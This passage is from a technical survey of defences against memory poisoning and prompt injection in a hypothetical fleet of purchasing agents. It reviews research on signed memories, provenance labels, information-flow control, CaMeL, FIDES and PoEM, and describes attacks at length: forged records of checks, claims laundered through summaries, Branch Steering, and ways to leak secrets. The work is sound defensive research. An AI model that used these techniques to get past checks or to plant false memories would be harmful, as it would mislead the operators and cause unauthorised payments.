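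The defence also needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and it reduced correct answers to ordinary questions from 90% to 85%. It is unclear how the labelling model would recognise a malicious answer in daily use, when nobody has told it the right one. In purchasing, the program could avoid this problem by counting how often each supplier wins. Sharma also tested a defence modelled on A-MemGuard, in which the program answers once with the retrieved notes and once without them, and uses the answer without notes if the two disagree. This did about as well, with the attack succeeding in 3.8% of trials, but it offers no worst-case guarantee.

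Sharma recommends replacing the server's key every 30 to 90 days, which invalidates all older memories. A purchasing company would lose its delivery history several times a year unless it signed the old notes again, and signing them without review would make any poisoned notes valid again too. Sharma leaves to future work the case where agents write to one another's memory, so any claim about how well SMSR would protect a fleet's shared memory is an inference.

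### MutMem and records of change

A memory has to change to stay useful. After K delivers late, the program may need to retrieve notes praising K less often. If it simply overwrites a number in the database, an investigator can't later distinguish that adjustment from an attacker's edit.

*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) describes a system that keeps every memory and adds a signed record each time a memory's retrieval weight changes. This weight, which ranges from 0.1 to 3.0, determines how readily a search returns the memory. With the default settings, one bad outcome lowers a weight of 1 to about 0.86. Each record contains the old and new weights, the company, the memory's identifier and a link to the memory's earlier history. Only a component called the housekeeper may sign these changes, and the program checks that its key was valid and unrevoked.

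In Saidi's tests, the system rejected all seven kinds of unauthorised change, including a signed record copied from another memory. It also detected all four kinds of direct tampering with the database. A complete signed change took about 5 milliseconds and added just under 1,000 bytes. Speed therefore doesn't seem to be a reason to leave changes unsigned, though these figures come from 20 changes on one machine.

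The signatures don't keep false passages out of memory. In a poisoning test, Saidi added 500 false passages, five for each of 100 questions, and the system signed and kept them all. A separate classifier then gave each one a signed label marking it as likely poison, and the search used these labels to leave the passages out.

| | Questions with poison among the top five results | Correct answers |
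|---|---|---|
| Poison present, labels ignored | 94 of 100 | 40% |
| Poison present, labels used | 0 of 100 | 65% |

The passages carried valid signatures in both cases, so the labels made the difference. Because Saidi had tuned the classifier on the same passages, the result is little evidence of how well it would handle new attacks. Keeping the poisoned text lets investigators see what the attacker added and reverse a mistaken label without losing the note.

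The successor, *MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026), is about letting an outsider check these records. It reports that two verifiers written in different programming languages agreed on all 72 test cases, but it adds no new results on how well the memory works. No outside team has repeated the original experiments.

It does explain why a verifier needs information from outside the evidence being checked. A bundle of signed records can include the public key needed to check them, but an attacker could forge the records and include a key that matches the forgeries. The verifier therefore has to get the key's fingerprint, a short value that identifies the key, through another channel. An attacker who replaces the records and every outside copy of the fingerprint can still present a consistent false history. The purchasing company should keep the fingerprint, like the latest chain value, where the memory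 store's administrators can't change it.

### Why a valid signature doesn't make a note true

As with signed packages, a valid signature on a note shows who signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but the note may still be false. If a purchasing agent saves K's false claim to be the preferred supplier, the chain protects that claim from alteration just as it protects delivery records.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* proposes signing each stored text together with its author, time and embedding (the list of numbers that a search uses to compare texts). This is meant to "eliminate" poisoning of the database that an agent searches. Sharma's results support that claim for an attacker who can only insert unsigned entries, but contradict it for one who can get an authorised writer to save the text, which is how Supplier K would most likely poison the database.

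Signatures are still useful after such an attack. If every agent has its own key, the operator can find out which agent saved K's claim and when, and look at what that agent was reading. To catch the claim before an agent acts on it, the program needs evidence from outside the note.

### Checking a claim against what the agent did

That evidence is easy to collect for one kind of claim. Agents often save notes about their own work, for example that they have confirmed a supplier's bank details. A later agent may reasonably skip the check if a note shows it was already done. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* presents an attack, FARMA, that forges such notes. The attacker adds records of checks that never happened, then more records that cite the first ones as established practice. None of these records contains instructions for the agent.

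The attack made an agent that imports medical records skip a required check in all 50 trials on each of three models. It succeeded in only 48% of trials on a shopping agent, probably because that agent had other evidence from the several product listings it could see when it decided. The purchasing agents resemble the shopping agent when they compare quotations, but approving a payment is closer to the medical case.

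The same paper's SENTINEL filter scores notes for signs of forgery and cut the attack's success rate to 0% on the medical and shopping agents. But in a preliminary test, it gave no significant protection once the attacker reworded the notes to avoid those signs. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested rewording more thoroughly and found that the attack succeeded about as often with SENTINEL as without it.

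Their own defence, PoEM, ignores the wording and keeps a separate log of safety steps that the agent has carried out. Only the code that runs a step can write to the log, and it adds an entry when the step takes place. Each entry contains the action, its subject, a step number and the previous tag, and gets its own HMAC tag in a chain like the one above.

When an agent proposes to skip a step, the program verifies the chain and looks in the log for an entry with the same action and subject. If it finds one, the agent may skip the step. Otherwise the program carries out the step, regardless of the notes in memory. For example, an attacker may plant ten notes that somebody has confirmed K's bank details. The log has no such entry, so the program confirms the details before paying. If someone deletes genuine entries from the end of the log, the fleet repeats some checks but doesn't skip any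 it needs.

Rahman and Kim compared PoEM with other defences on three tasks: importing a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase. The table shows how often reworded forgeries succeeded, and how often GPT-4o could still skip a step that had really happened.

| Defence | Attack success, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate skips kept, GPT-4o |
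|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| SENTINEL | 99% | 99% | 43% | 67% |
| Rejecting unusual notes | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Signed notes | 99% | 99% | 44% | 100% |
| Always performing the step | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PoEM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Signing made no difference because the attacker controlled an authorised writer. SENTINEL also blocked a third of legitimate skips, whereas its inventors had found no false positives in 326 honest notes. Rahman and Kim included honest notes worded like an audit log, which the filter flagged as forgeries.

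Across all nine combinations of model and task, PoEM blocked every attack and allowed every skip that the log supported. The program is designed never to allow a skip without a log entry, so the experiment mainly shows that the code works as intended. PoEM also withstood three attacks aimed at it directly, including a forged log entry and a genuine entry for a different subject. With 1,000 log entries, a check took about 1.5 milliseconds, while one model call took more than a second.

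### What the log leaves unprotected

PoEM protects only the decisions that someone has connected to the log. If the company requires a bank-detail check before each payment, the log can enforce it. PoEM would ignore K's claim to be the preferred supplier, because that claim isn't about a completed step. The company could require agents to compare three quotations before every order and log the comparison, but an agent might still choose K afterwards.

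A log entry also lets agents skip the check indefinitely. If an agent confirmed K's account in March and someone changes the account number in June, the March entry would still count unless the company gave entries an expiry date. Using the exact account number as the entry's subject, instead of the supplier's name, would be safer. The entry, as Rahman and Kim define it, also has no field for the outcome, so an agent could skip a check that had previously failed. Operators should add the result to the entry and allow a skip only if the check passed.

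The evidence is also narrow. Rahman and Kim tested three older models on three simulated tasks, and ran a small trial of two of those tasks in LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents. Their paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed. They tested single agents, so it is an inference that the method would work if 400 agents shared one log. With a shared log, an attacker who took over the code that executes actions on one machine could add false entries that let the other 399 skip checks. If each machine had its own key, the operator could at least revoke the compromised machine's key and ignore its entries.

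### Are stronger models easier to fool?

Rahman and Kim also report what they call a capability paradox. Reworded forgeries succeeded in at least 98% of trials on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but in only 44% on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They suggest that a stronger model is better at understanding a hint that a check has already been done, and so is more likely to skip the check. They conclude that the threat grows as models improve.

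Three models are too few to establish a trend, especially when two come from the same family, though the explanation is plausible. Forgeries that stated the claim openly succeeded every time on all three. In a separate test, where a language model wrote the forgeries, 100% of them worked on GPT-4o-mini, 77% on the stronger GPT-4o and 62% on Llama. The search stopped after ten successes, which makes these rates imprecise, but they don't rise steadily with capability.

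A more capable model might also ask for proof that a check took place, which would reverse the pattern. None of these tests used a model recent enough to show whether that has happened. The worm experiments described earlier included newer models, and a model's resistance to one kind of text was a poor predictor of its resistance to another. Operators therefore shouldn't assume that a model upgrade will make forged notes more or less effective, and should repeat the test on each model before the fleet uses it.

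## Tracking where information came from

A signature on a note identifies the purchasing agent that saved it, but doesn't show that the agent was paraphrasing Supplier K's page. A provenance label shows this because it records where the note's information came from. Information-flow control attaches such labels to all the data a program handles, copies them to anything the program derives from that data, and checks them before sensitive actions.

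The check doesn't depend on wording, so an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing a claim. It also doesn't measure whether a claim is true, so K's page gets the same label whether or not K is honest.

### The rule for combining labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two trust levels, trusted and untrusted. Three are more convenient for a purchasing fleet:

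- Level 0 (trusted) covers instructions from the purchasing department and its list of approved suppliers.
- Level 1 (internal) covers results from the company's own systems, such as the delivery database.
- Level 2 (untrusted) covers supplier pages, emails and anything else that outsiders can write.

If the program derives an item y from the items x₁ to xₙ, then y gets the least trusted of their labels:

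L(y) = max(L(x₁), …, L(xₙ))

Nine delivery records and one supplier page therefore produce a level 2 summary. When a language model writes the summary, Costa and colleagues count everything in its context as an input, because they can't trace precisely which parts shaped the model's answer.

Each action also has a limit. The program allows action a only if

max(labels of everything that influenced a) ≤ limit(a).

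Searching the web might have a limit of 2 and placing an order a limit of 1.

Costa and colleagues apply a similar rule to secrets. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both. In purchasing, a label listing the permitted readers could stop an agent from sending K's confidential quotation to a competitor.

### One order, step by step

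Suppose agent 12 reads K's claim to preferred status and saves a paraphrase of it as a note. Agent 305 later retrieves the note and proposes placing an order with K. The table compares labels that attach only to the original text with labels that the program passes on.

| Step | Label on original text only | Inherited label |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 12 reads K's page | 2 | 2 |
| Agent 12 writes a note about it | 1, because an internal agent wrote it | 2, from the page |
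| Agent 305 loads the note, an order request (0) and delivery records (1) | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 305 proposes an order to K (limit 1) | Allowed | Refused |

In the middle column, the label is attached to K's sentences. The note contains none of them, so the program treats it as new text and labels it by its author. The summary keeps K's claim but loses its origin, which is laundering. With inherited labels, the note's wording doesn't affect its label. The label has to be part of what the agent signs, or someone with database access could change the 2 to a 0.

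But this rule would stop all purchasing, because every order depends on a quotation and every quotation is level 2. The company needs a separate rule for each field of an order, because K is the right source for its price but not for its status. The program could accept the price from the quotation, the quantity from the order request, the supplier's name from the approved list and the bank account from the company's records.

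These rules keep out unapproved suppliers but don't stop an agent from favouring one approved supplier over another. If K is already on the list, the note could lead agent 305 to choose K over a cheaper competitor, and every field of the order would still pass. To prevent that, the program has to keep the note from the agent while it chooses a supplier, or compare the prices itself.

### MemLineage

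*MemLineage* describes a memory store that works along these lines. Each entry records its writer, its trust level, hashes of its source and of the context at the time of writing, and a list of parents, which are the earlier entries that may have influenced it. Each parent p of an entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how strong that influence was. The trust level, where a higher number means less trusted, comes only from parents whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

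trust(c) = max{ trust(p) : w(p, c) > τ }

An untrusted label is guaranteed to survive any chain of summaries in which every link's weight exceeds the threshold. The proof is a short pen-and-paper induction, and the guarantee is only as useful as the weights are accurate.

The simplest way to set the weights is to give every entry in the agent's context a weight of 1. This rarely misses an influence but labels many harmless notes as untrusted. A second language model can instead score each parent's influence, but scores may fall as summaries build on other summaries. If the first link scores 0.9 and each later link scores 70% of the one before, the fifth scores about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth note loses its untrusted label.

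When no parent exceeds the threshold, *MemLineage* marks the entry as trusted by default. The paper calls this conservative, but it is the riskier choice for security because an attacker benefits from every influence the system misses. In the paper's tests, attacks got through when the agent failed to record the untrusted parent or gave it a weight of only 0.2. A stricter setting, which refuses sensitive actions based on notes without recorded parents, stopped that attack but also blocked a legitimate reminder that a user had saved directly.

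In three scripted attacks, signatures alone stopped one and *MemLineage* stopped all three. In the test closest to purchasing, which used live models, an agent summarised a vendor's document into memory in one session and used only the summary in the next. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent took the attacker's action in 5 of 20 runs without a defence and in none of 20 with *MemLineage*. With so few runs, the true rate with *MemLineage* could still be as high as 16%.

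Another test supports setting rules for each field. In 13 cases, the agent's context contained both trusted and untrusted material. One rule blocked sensitive actions whenever anything in the context was untrusted, so it allowed none of the 13 intended actions. Rules for each field allowed nine, sometimes by replacing the attacker's value with a trusted one, and still blocked every value the attacker supplied.

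### Authority that depends on origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) argues that attackers can also manipulate records of parents. An attacker can launder a claim through the agent's summary, through a trusted tool that repeats its input, or by planting several items that agree with one another. For example, a translation service that the company trusts would return K's claim in another language under the service's own name.

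In Louck's system, TMA-NM, a monitor outside the language model controls the labels. The monitor stores each item with its content, origin, scope, time of writing and permitted use. It determines the origin from the channel the item arrived through, never from the item's content. Untrusted items can't justify a sensitive action, and neither can anything an agent or tool derives from them.

An untrusted value can still lead to an action if at least two independent trusted sources confirm it or the user authorises that exact action. The authorisation works once and covers one tool, value and amount, so nobody can reuse it for a different payment. Louck calls this authority "non-malleable" because an attacker can't raise it by rewording or repeating a claim.

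To check the design, Louck described it in TLA+, a language that lets a checking program explore every state a system can reach. The model has three memory slots and at most two sessions, and it requires two confirming sources. The checker found no violation in any of the 3,270 reachable states. When the decision relied on content or on an editable record of parents, the checker found an attack in which an untrusted item is written, paraphrased and acted on. A second check showed that no single step can break the security condition. Louck argues by hand that this result holds for any number of items and sessions.

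The proofs assume that the monitor labels every arriving item correctly, that attackers can't forge labels or take over the user's authorisation channel, and that the confirming sources are independent. They also assume that the monitor can trace a proposed value to the memories it came from. This is hard when a language model has combined several memories, and Louck lists it as a limitation. The machine check therefore supports the rule, but an operator still has to show that the fleet's software labels items correctly.

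Louck compared TMA-NM with other kinds of defence on eight models. The table shows how often the attacker's action went through.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Scoring content for trust | 0% | 68% |
| Tracking parents | 0% | 47% |
| Flow control within one session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

All five defences allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had confirmed. But the comparison is weaker than it looks, because Louck wrote simplified versions of the rival defences. The version that tracks parents loses the link whenever an agent summarises, whereas *MemLineage* can keep it by counting everything in the context as a parent. The single-session version assumes clean memory, so it was bound to fail a test of poisoned memory.

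In TMA-NM's own test with Mem0, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the defence and in none of 96 with it. The labels survived Mem0's rewriting because the monitor kept its own record of them.

The tests covered the memory of single agents, and Louck leaves memory shared between agents out of scope. TMA-NM also doesn't prevent untrusted notes from biasing an agent's answers. K's claim could still influence a recommendation that a human buyer reads and follows.

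### CaMeL and FIDES

Two other designs keep untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the first, CaMeL, in which one language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, extracts values from untrusted pages. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it.

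If the first model were asked to buy 1,000 bolts from the cheapest approved supplier, it would write a program that fetches quotes, extracts the prices, picks the lowest and places the order. The model never reads K's claim to preferred status, and the program has no step that uses it.

K can still influence the values. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) calls one such attack Branch Steering. The attacker manipulates what the program observes so that it takes a harmful branch already in the plan. If K leaves delivery costs out of its price, the program may choose K even though it follows every step correctly.

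The second design, FIDES, comes from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft. When a tool returns something less trusted than the current context, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If the next step depends on the contents, an isolated model reads them and answers in a fixed format, such as yes or no. An operator may accept such an answer in a sensitive action, because a yes or no has no room for a hidden instruction. But in purchasing, a single yes to "Is K the better choice?" may be enough to get K chosen.

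Both teams tested their designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents that use tools. With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every attack. On average, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1. Without policy checks, attacks got through every planner that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, so the protection comes from the checks as well as the separation. GPT-4o and o1 are now old, so the gains may differ on current models.

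Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its checks on as with them off. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It runs on an interpreter whose security theorems they proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

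Garby and colleagues also describe two ways to get secrets out of CaMeL. CaMeL updates a variable's label only if the program changes the variable, so if a secret causes the variable to stay unchanged, the label doesn't record the secret's influence. CaMeL also retries failed runs in a loop that it doesn't track. Whether a check blocked a run can depend on a secret, so an attacker can learn the secret one bit at a time. K might use either leak to learn a competitor's price, though neither directly changes an order. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that the Python features CaMeL inherits make it hard to give strong guarantees about information flow.

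*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) reports that FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which untrusted information affected an action only indirectly, by influencing which path the agent took. It also wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases in which no untrusted information had reached the action. The paper proposes a rival tracker, which did much better on both counts, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. But Costa and colleagues themselves say that FIDES's secrecy guarantee doesn't cover indirect flows.

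Neither design alone solves the problem in the worked example. According to *MemLineage*, FIDES doesn't keep its labels when an agent saves a derived note, so a fleet that uses FIDES would also need labels in the memory store.

### When almost everything becomes untrusted

Labels only become more restrictive, so they tend to spread. Researchers call this label creep. Suppose 2% of the notes in the shared store are untrusted and an agent loads 20 at random. The chance that at least one is untrusted is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and if one is, anything the agent then writes is also labelled untrusted. Once 10% of the store is untrusted, the chance rises to 88%.

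*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured how a system's layout affects how restrictive labels spread. It simulated 5 to 20 tool-using agents without running a language model. In one test, five agents shared tasks of 20 tool calls, four of which introduced a restrictive label. Sending messages through a central coordinator instead of direct links raised the share of labelled calls by about 5 percentage points, because the coordinator picked up labels and passed them on.

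Direct links between all 400 purchasing agents would avoid this, but the company would have to monitor 79,800 links. The links would also give a worm more routes, so limiting label creep this way may conflict with limiting contact between agents to slow an attack. Concentrating the risky tool calls in a few agents also helped. For example, the company could let 20 agents read supplier pages and pass on only prices and dates in fixed fields. Gregory and colleagues conclude that no layout can remove the problem completely.

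More precise tracking also helps. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and drops the labels of the others. With a Qwen3-8B agent, it removed 50.0% of label creep, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. The misses are a drawback because attackers can look for cases in which the tracker fails to detect their text's influence.

The remaining option is endorsement, in which an authorised person or rule raises an item's trust level. If the 400 agents place 20,000 orders a month and a person spends two minutes confirming each one, the confirmations take about 667 hours a month, or roughly the work of four full-time employees. Endorsing each supplier and its bank account once, then letting agents order from that supplier up to a fixed amount, takes much less work. However, an attacker can still act freely within that narrow permission.

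*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points to work that reduces approval requests by having the agent consider labels when it plans. *APPA* (2026) uses conversion rules that an operator registers in advance. A wrong rule can let through an action that the original label would have blocked, so the rules need as much review as the instruction file.

### When trusted sources are wrong

A false entry in the approved list has level 0 and passes every check. Labels don't help here, because the error is in the source the company decided to trust.

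Louck's remedy is to require confirmation from more than one source. In a test on three models, no attack succeeded when the attacker controlled one trusted source and the monitor required two, but 67% of attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled two independent sources. Requiring three sources brought the rate back to zero, but an action with only two confirmations then has to wait for a person.

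Louck recommends two sources for routine, reversible actions and three or more for large payments. It is unclear how often two sources are available for routine purchases. The company's records and a bank can both confirm K's account number, but perhaps only the delivery database can confirm that K delivers on time. Two independent sources can also contain the same error without any attack, for example if neither has recorded a merger.

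### When false sources confirm one another

Four notes that all repeat K's page could pass for a majority in A-MemGuard. TMA-NM doesn't count them, because untrusted items can't confirm anything, however many there are.

Dependence between trusted sources is harder to detect. For example, the company might consult two supplier-rating services that both buy their data from a third. In Louck's test, an attacker who compromised two sources with a shared origin succeeded in 67% of cases when the monitor counted them separately, and in none when it counted them as one. But the monitor can count them as one only if someone finds out where each service gets its data, which the services may not disclose, and checks again when they change providers.

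### When labels don't cross a boundary

Labels can disappear when one agent asks another for help. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent treated the database text as untrusted, but included the summary in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the data to an outsider.

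Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels and passes the labels along. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Although the last two figures are close, the demonstration shows that an attacker who targets the boundary can get through when each agent runs CaMeL separately. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer legitimate tasks, though the drop was small for the strongest models.

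None of these studies tested labels that pass between companies, where the problem is probably worse. If K's sales agent sends a message marked "trusted", the purchasing company has only K's word that the label is right. *MemLineage* puts messages from agents on machines the operator doesn't control in its least trusted class. This is safe but ignores useful differences, since K's stock figures may be far more reliable than its marketing. Louck suggests a federation of authorities that vouch for where information came from, but leaves it to future work.

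Until something like that exists, the company can give each partner a narrow permission. For example, it could let a carrier's signed messages update an order's delivery date and nothing else. Someone would have to agree with every partner on which fields it may update and keep that list current, and a compromised carrier could still make K's deliveries look on time.

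## Choosing defences for each attack path and restoring a compromised fleet

Provenance labels can keep Supplier K's claims from authorising an order, but they can't correct a false entry in the company's own supplier list. Every other defence has gaps too, so the purchasing company has to combine several.

The table compares six of the defences. In verification before action, ordinary code checks each order against the company's records just before the order is sent. Isolation restricts which agents can message each other, share a store or reach the internet.

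"Stops" means a defence blocks the usual form of the attack if the company sets it up correctly. "Limits" means it makes the attack less likely to succeed or reduces its reach. "Misses" means it has little or no effect. Nobody has tested all 36 combinations on a large fleet, so the marks are judgements based on how each defence works and on tests with single agents or small groups.

| Attack path | Sanitisation | Tamper-evident memory | Provenance checks | Verification before action | Isolation between agents | Fleet-wide monitoring |
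|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside content | Limits | Misses | Stops | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Direct edit to the memory store | Limits | Stops | Misses | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Compromised authorised writer | Limits | Misses | Misses | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Shared instruction files and packages | Limits | Misses | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |
| Messages between agents | Limits | Misses | Limits | Limits | Stops | Limits |
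| Slow pressure | Misses | Misses | Misses | Limits | Misses | Limits |

Tamper-evident memory stops an attacker from editing an agent's notes directly, but it doesn't catch a note the agent saves after reading a poisoned page, because the agent signs that note itself. Provenance checks catch the note by the label it inherits from the page, but only if the label is signed too, so the company needs both defences.

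Provenance "stops" an attack only when a rule covers the action, such as adding a supplier or changing a bank account, so an attacker can still sway a close choice between approved suppliers.

Neither defence catches a corrupted trusted source, for example a hijacked import job. Verification helps only if it uses a different source, such as the delivery database.

Slow pressure through true but selected facts is even harder to defend against, because the signatures and labels are all correct. Code that compares the quotations again would catch an order where K costs more, but not one where two suppliers are about equal. Isolation doesn't help if every group reads K's page. The remaining defence is monitoring, which detects the shift only after the agents have placed some of the orders.

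No defence stops an attack through an authorised writer, a shared file or slow pressure. The company therefore also needs a way to recover.

### How much the agents' design matters

In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues compared eight agent designs, all running on Qwen2.5-32B. They gave each design the same 91 research tasks and tried 14 kinds of attack over many turns. An attack counted as successful if, for example, the agent used a forbidden tool, obeyed someone without authority or accepted a changed objective.

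On average, attacks succeeded 29% of the time against LangGraph and 51% against AutoGPT. They succeeded more often against designs with wider tool access, more retries or weaker separation between planning, memory and tools. In two of the designs, blocking the agent's writes to persistent memory reduced the success of poisoned search material and manipulated plans by up to 35%.

The researchers also loosened the agents' settings one at a time. Attacks that abused code execution rose from 22% to 49%, and attacks through delegated tasks from 18% to 46%. The rates for poisoned search material and manipulated plans changed by less than 10 percentage points. A company can therefore reduce some risks by tightening limits on tools and retries, but defending against poisoned material probably requires changing how agents store and use what they read.

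The paper's success rates for individual attacks may be unreliable. It classes all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, which by its own definition means a success rate of at least 30%, but elsewhere it gives an average below 20%. The model tested is also old, although the researchers report that the differences between designs held in a partial test on another model.

### Isolating groups of agents

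*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes one proposed safeguard, which is to let no single agent combine three abilities: reading private data, reading untrusted content and communicating with outsiders. An agent with all three is especially dangerous.

A purchasing agent often reads confidential quotations, opens suppliers' pages and sends emails. The rule is meant to prevent data theft, but the company could adapt it to drift so that no agent should combine reading suppliers' pages, writing to the shared store and placing orders. One group of agents could read the pages, another could choose suppliers and a third could approve payments, with only fixed fields passing between them.

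The company could also divide the memory store, for example into eight stores serving 50 agents each. A poisoned note would then directly reach at most 50 agents instead of 400, but a useful warning that a supplier has run out of bolts would also reach only 50. The company could recover much of the benefit of sharing by letting the stores exchange prices, stock levels and delivery dates, but not free text.

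A company can usually add some kinds of isolation without changing which agents work together. OpenClaw's sandbox, for example, stopped AgentWorm in every trial by discarding changes to the instruction file.

### What defences cost when nobody attacks

Nearly all of a fleet's work is harmless, so a defence that interferes with it can do more damage than the attacks it prevents. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured this interference for four simple defences. An agent answered 255 questions about five long, attack-free conversations, three times with each defence.

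Sanitisation searched messages for eight patterns typical of injections. The provenance check blocked messages that didn't come from the user. Anomaly detection used a language model to judge whether each message looked suspicious, and the retrieval check used it to judge whether to trust each memory the agent retrieved.

| Defence | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Added tokens | Harmless items blocked |
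|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | +0.7 | 0% | None |
| Provenance check | +0.8 | 0% | None |
| Anomaly detection | +4.7 | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
| Retrieval check | +0.6 | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
| All four | +4.7 | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages, 1.3% of memories |

None of the defences caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the margins of error were between 2.4 and 4.6 points. A loss of 2 points could therefore go unnoticed, and it would mean 400 more bad decisions among 20,000 purchasing decisions a month. Bhowmik doesn't count the gains of 4.7 points as a benefit. Blocking one message changes which memories the agent saves afterwards. Accuracy in one conversation also moved by 9 points with the provenance check, even though that check never blocked anything.

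The provenance check couldn't have blocked anything, because the messages had no record of their origin. Its lack of drawbacks is therefore little evidence that a check that restricts actions would have none. CaMeL's checks, for comparison, halved the number of banking tasks it completed in one test.

Measuring accuracy also missed some of the harm. The retrieval check withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions. A manual review of 50 withheld memories found a good reason for withholding only two, and 26 of the other 48 were relevant to the question. Only three of those omissions turned a right answer into a wrong one. If the same rate applied to the purchasing fleet, its agents would make about 2,980 decisions a month without a memory they had retrieved. These omissions could matter more in purchasing, where a single note about late deliveries may settle the choice.

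The check judged each memory without seeing the question or the message it came from. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, but hasn't tested this.

An earlier version of the study reported a loss of 4.4 points from the retrieval check, but about 2.9 of those came from running the check and its answers on a different model from the baseline. The purchasing company should therefore keep the agents' model the same in both groups when it measures a defence.

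The drawbacks can be much larger than these. Bhowmik cites an AgentDojo result in which a prompt-injection detector cut the share of harmless tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### Why failure rates don't simply multiply

Suppose a write filter misses 20% of attacks and a retrieval check also misses 20%. Multiplying the two gives 4%, but this is correct only if the attacks that get past the filter are no harder for the retrieval check than any others. The general formula is

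P(both miss) = P(filter misses) × P(check misses, given that the filter missed).

If every attack that evades the filter also evades the check, the last term is 100% and the two defences together still miss 20%. For two defences with the same miss rate p and a correlation r between their failures, the combined rate is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

At p = 0.20 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%, three times what multiplication suggests.

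The MPBench results show one way such a correlation arises. PromptArmor missed about 32% of all attacks and PIGuard about 62%, so if they failed independently, both would miss about 20%. But on weak-signal attacks, such as plausible false facts, they missed 57.5% and 81.7%, and the same calculation gives 47%. That figure is correct only if the filters fail independently within that group, which nobody has measured.

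An attacker can also search for text that defeats both filters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites Nasr and colleagues, who tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of many of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

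To measure the overlap, the company can run the same 200 attacks through both defences and count the ones that both miss. If each defence misses 40 and the misses are independent, about eight attacks should get past both. If 30 get past both, the combined miss rate is 15%.

Defences work better together when they fail for different reasons. Two filters built on similar language models may accept the same well-written lie. Pairing one filter with code that takes the bank account number from company records makes it less likely that both defences fail, because wording that gets past the filter has no effect on the code.

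In a related approach, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats the stages of a multi-stage attack as conditions that must all hold, rather than multiplying their probabilities. A defender can then look for a condition the attacker can't do without. For example, an attacker who wants to redirect a payment needs an agent with permission to change the account, however they reach that agent.

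### An order of work for the 400 agents

If its budget is limited, the company should start with measures that protect against several attack paths and don't depend on a model recognising an attack. No study has compared orders for adopting these measures, so this one is a judgement.

| Step | Work | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make instruction files read-only, pin packages and restrict outgoing connections | In an isolated copy, a test agent tries to change every automatically loaded file, install an altered package and contact an unknown address. Every attempt fails. |
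| 2 | Keep backups that agents can't reach, and log which entries each agent reads and writes | Staff restore the store as it was on a chosen date within one working day, and trace a planted note to everything derived from it. |
| 3 | Check the supplier's status, the price comparison and the bank account in code before each order | Agents receive false memories in 300 test tasks. No order goes out with a false value. |
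| 4 | Separate the agents that read pages, choose suppliers and approve payments, and divide the store | Staff plant a harmless, traceable note in one group. After a week of ordinary work, no agent in another group has received it. |
| 5 | Sign notes with separate keys, and attach labels that summaries inherit | The program detects an edited note, a deleted note and an old version of the whole store. An untrusted label survives five rounds of summarising. |
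| 6 | Chart orders by product group, and keep a comparison group | Staff add a 2-point shift towards K to old order data. The chart raises an alarm within the time the company has set. |
| 7 | Add filters when agents save and retrieve notes | Testers who know the filters try 20 wordings of each attack. The share that changes an order and the share of honest notes lost both stay below limits set beforehand. |

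The first step mostly involves changing settings, and it protects the files that reach all 400 agents. Backups and logs come next because the company can't create them after an attack. The company should also start recording orders by product group immediately, since the charts in step 6 will be based on that history.

Step 3 protects payments whichever path the attacker used. Even if none of the 300 test orders contains a false value, the true failure rate could be as high as 1%, or 200 of 20,000 orders a month, so someone should also read the code and confirm that an agent can't bypass it.

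Filters come last because they miss many plausible facts and create work for reviewers. A simple filter that removes hidden text is an exception, and the company could add it in the first week.

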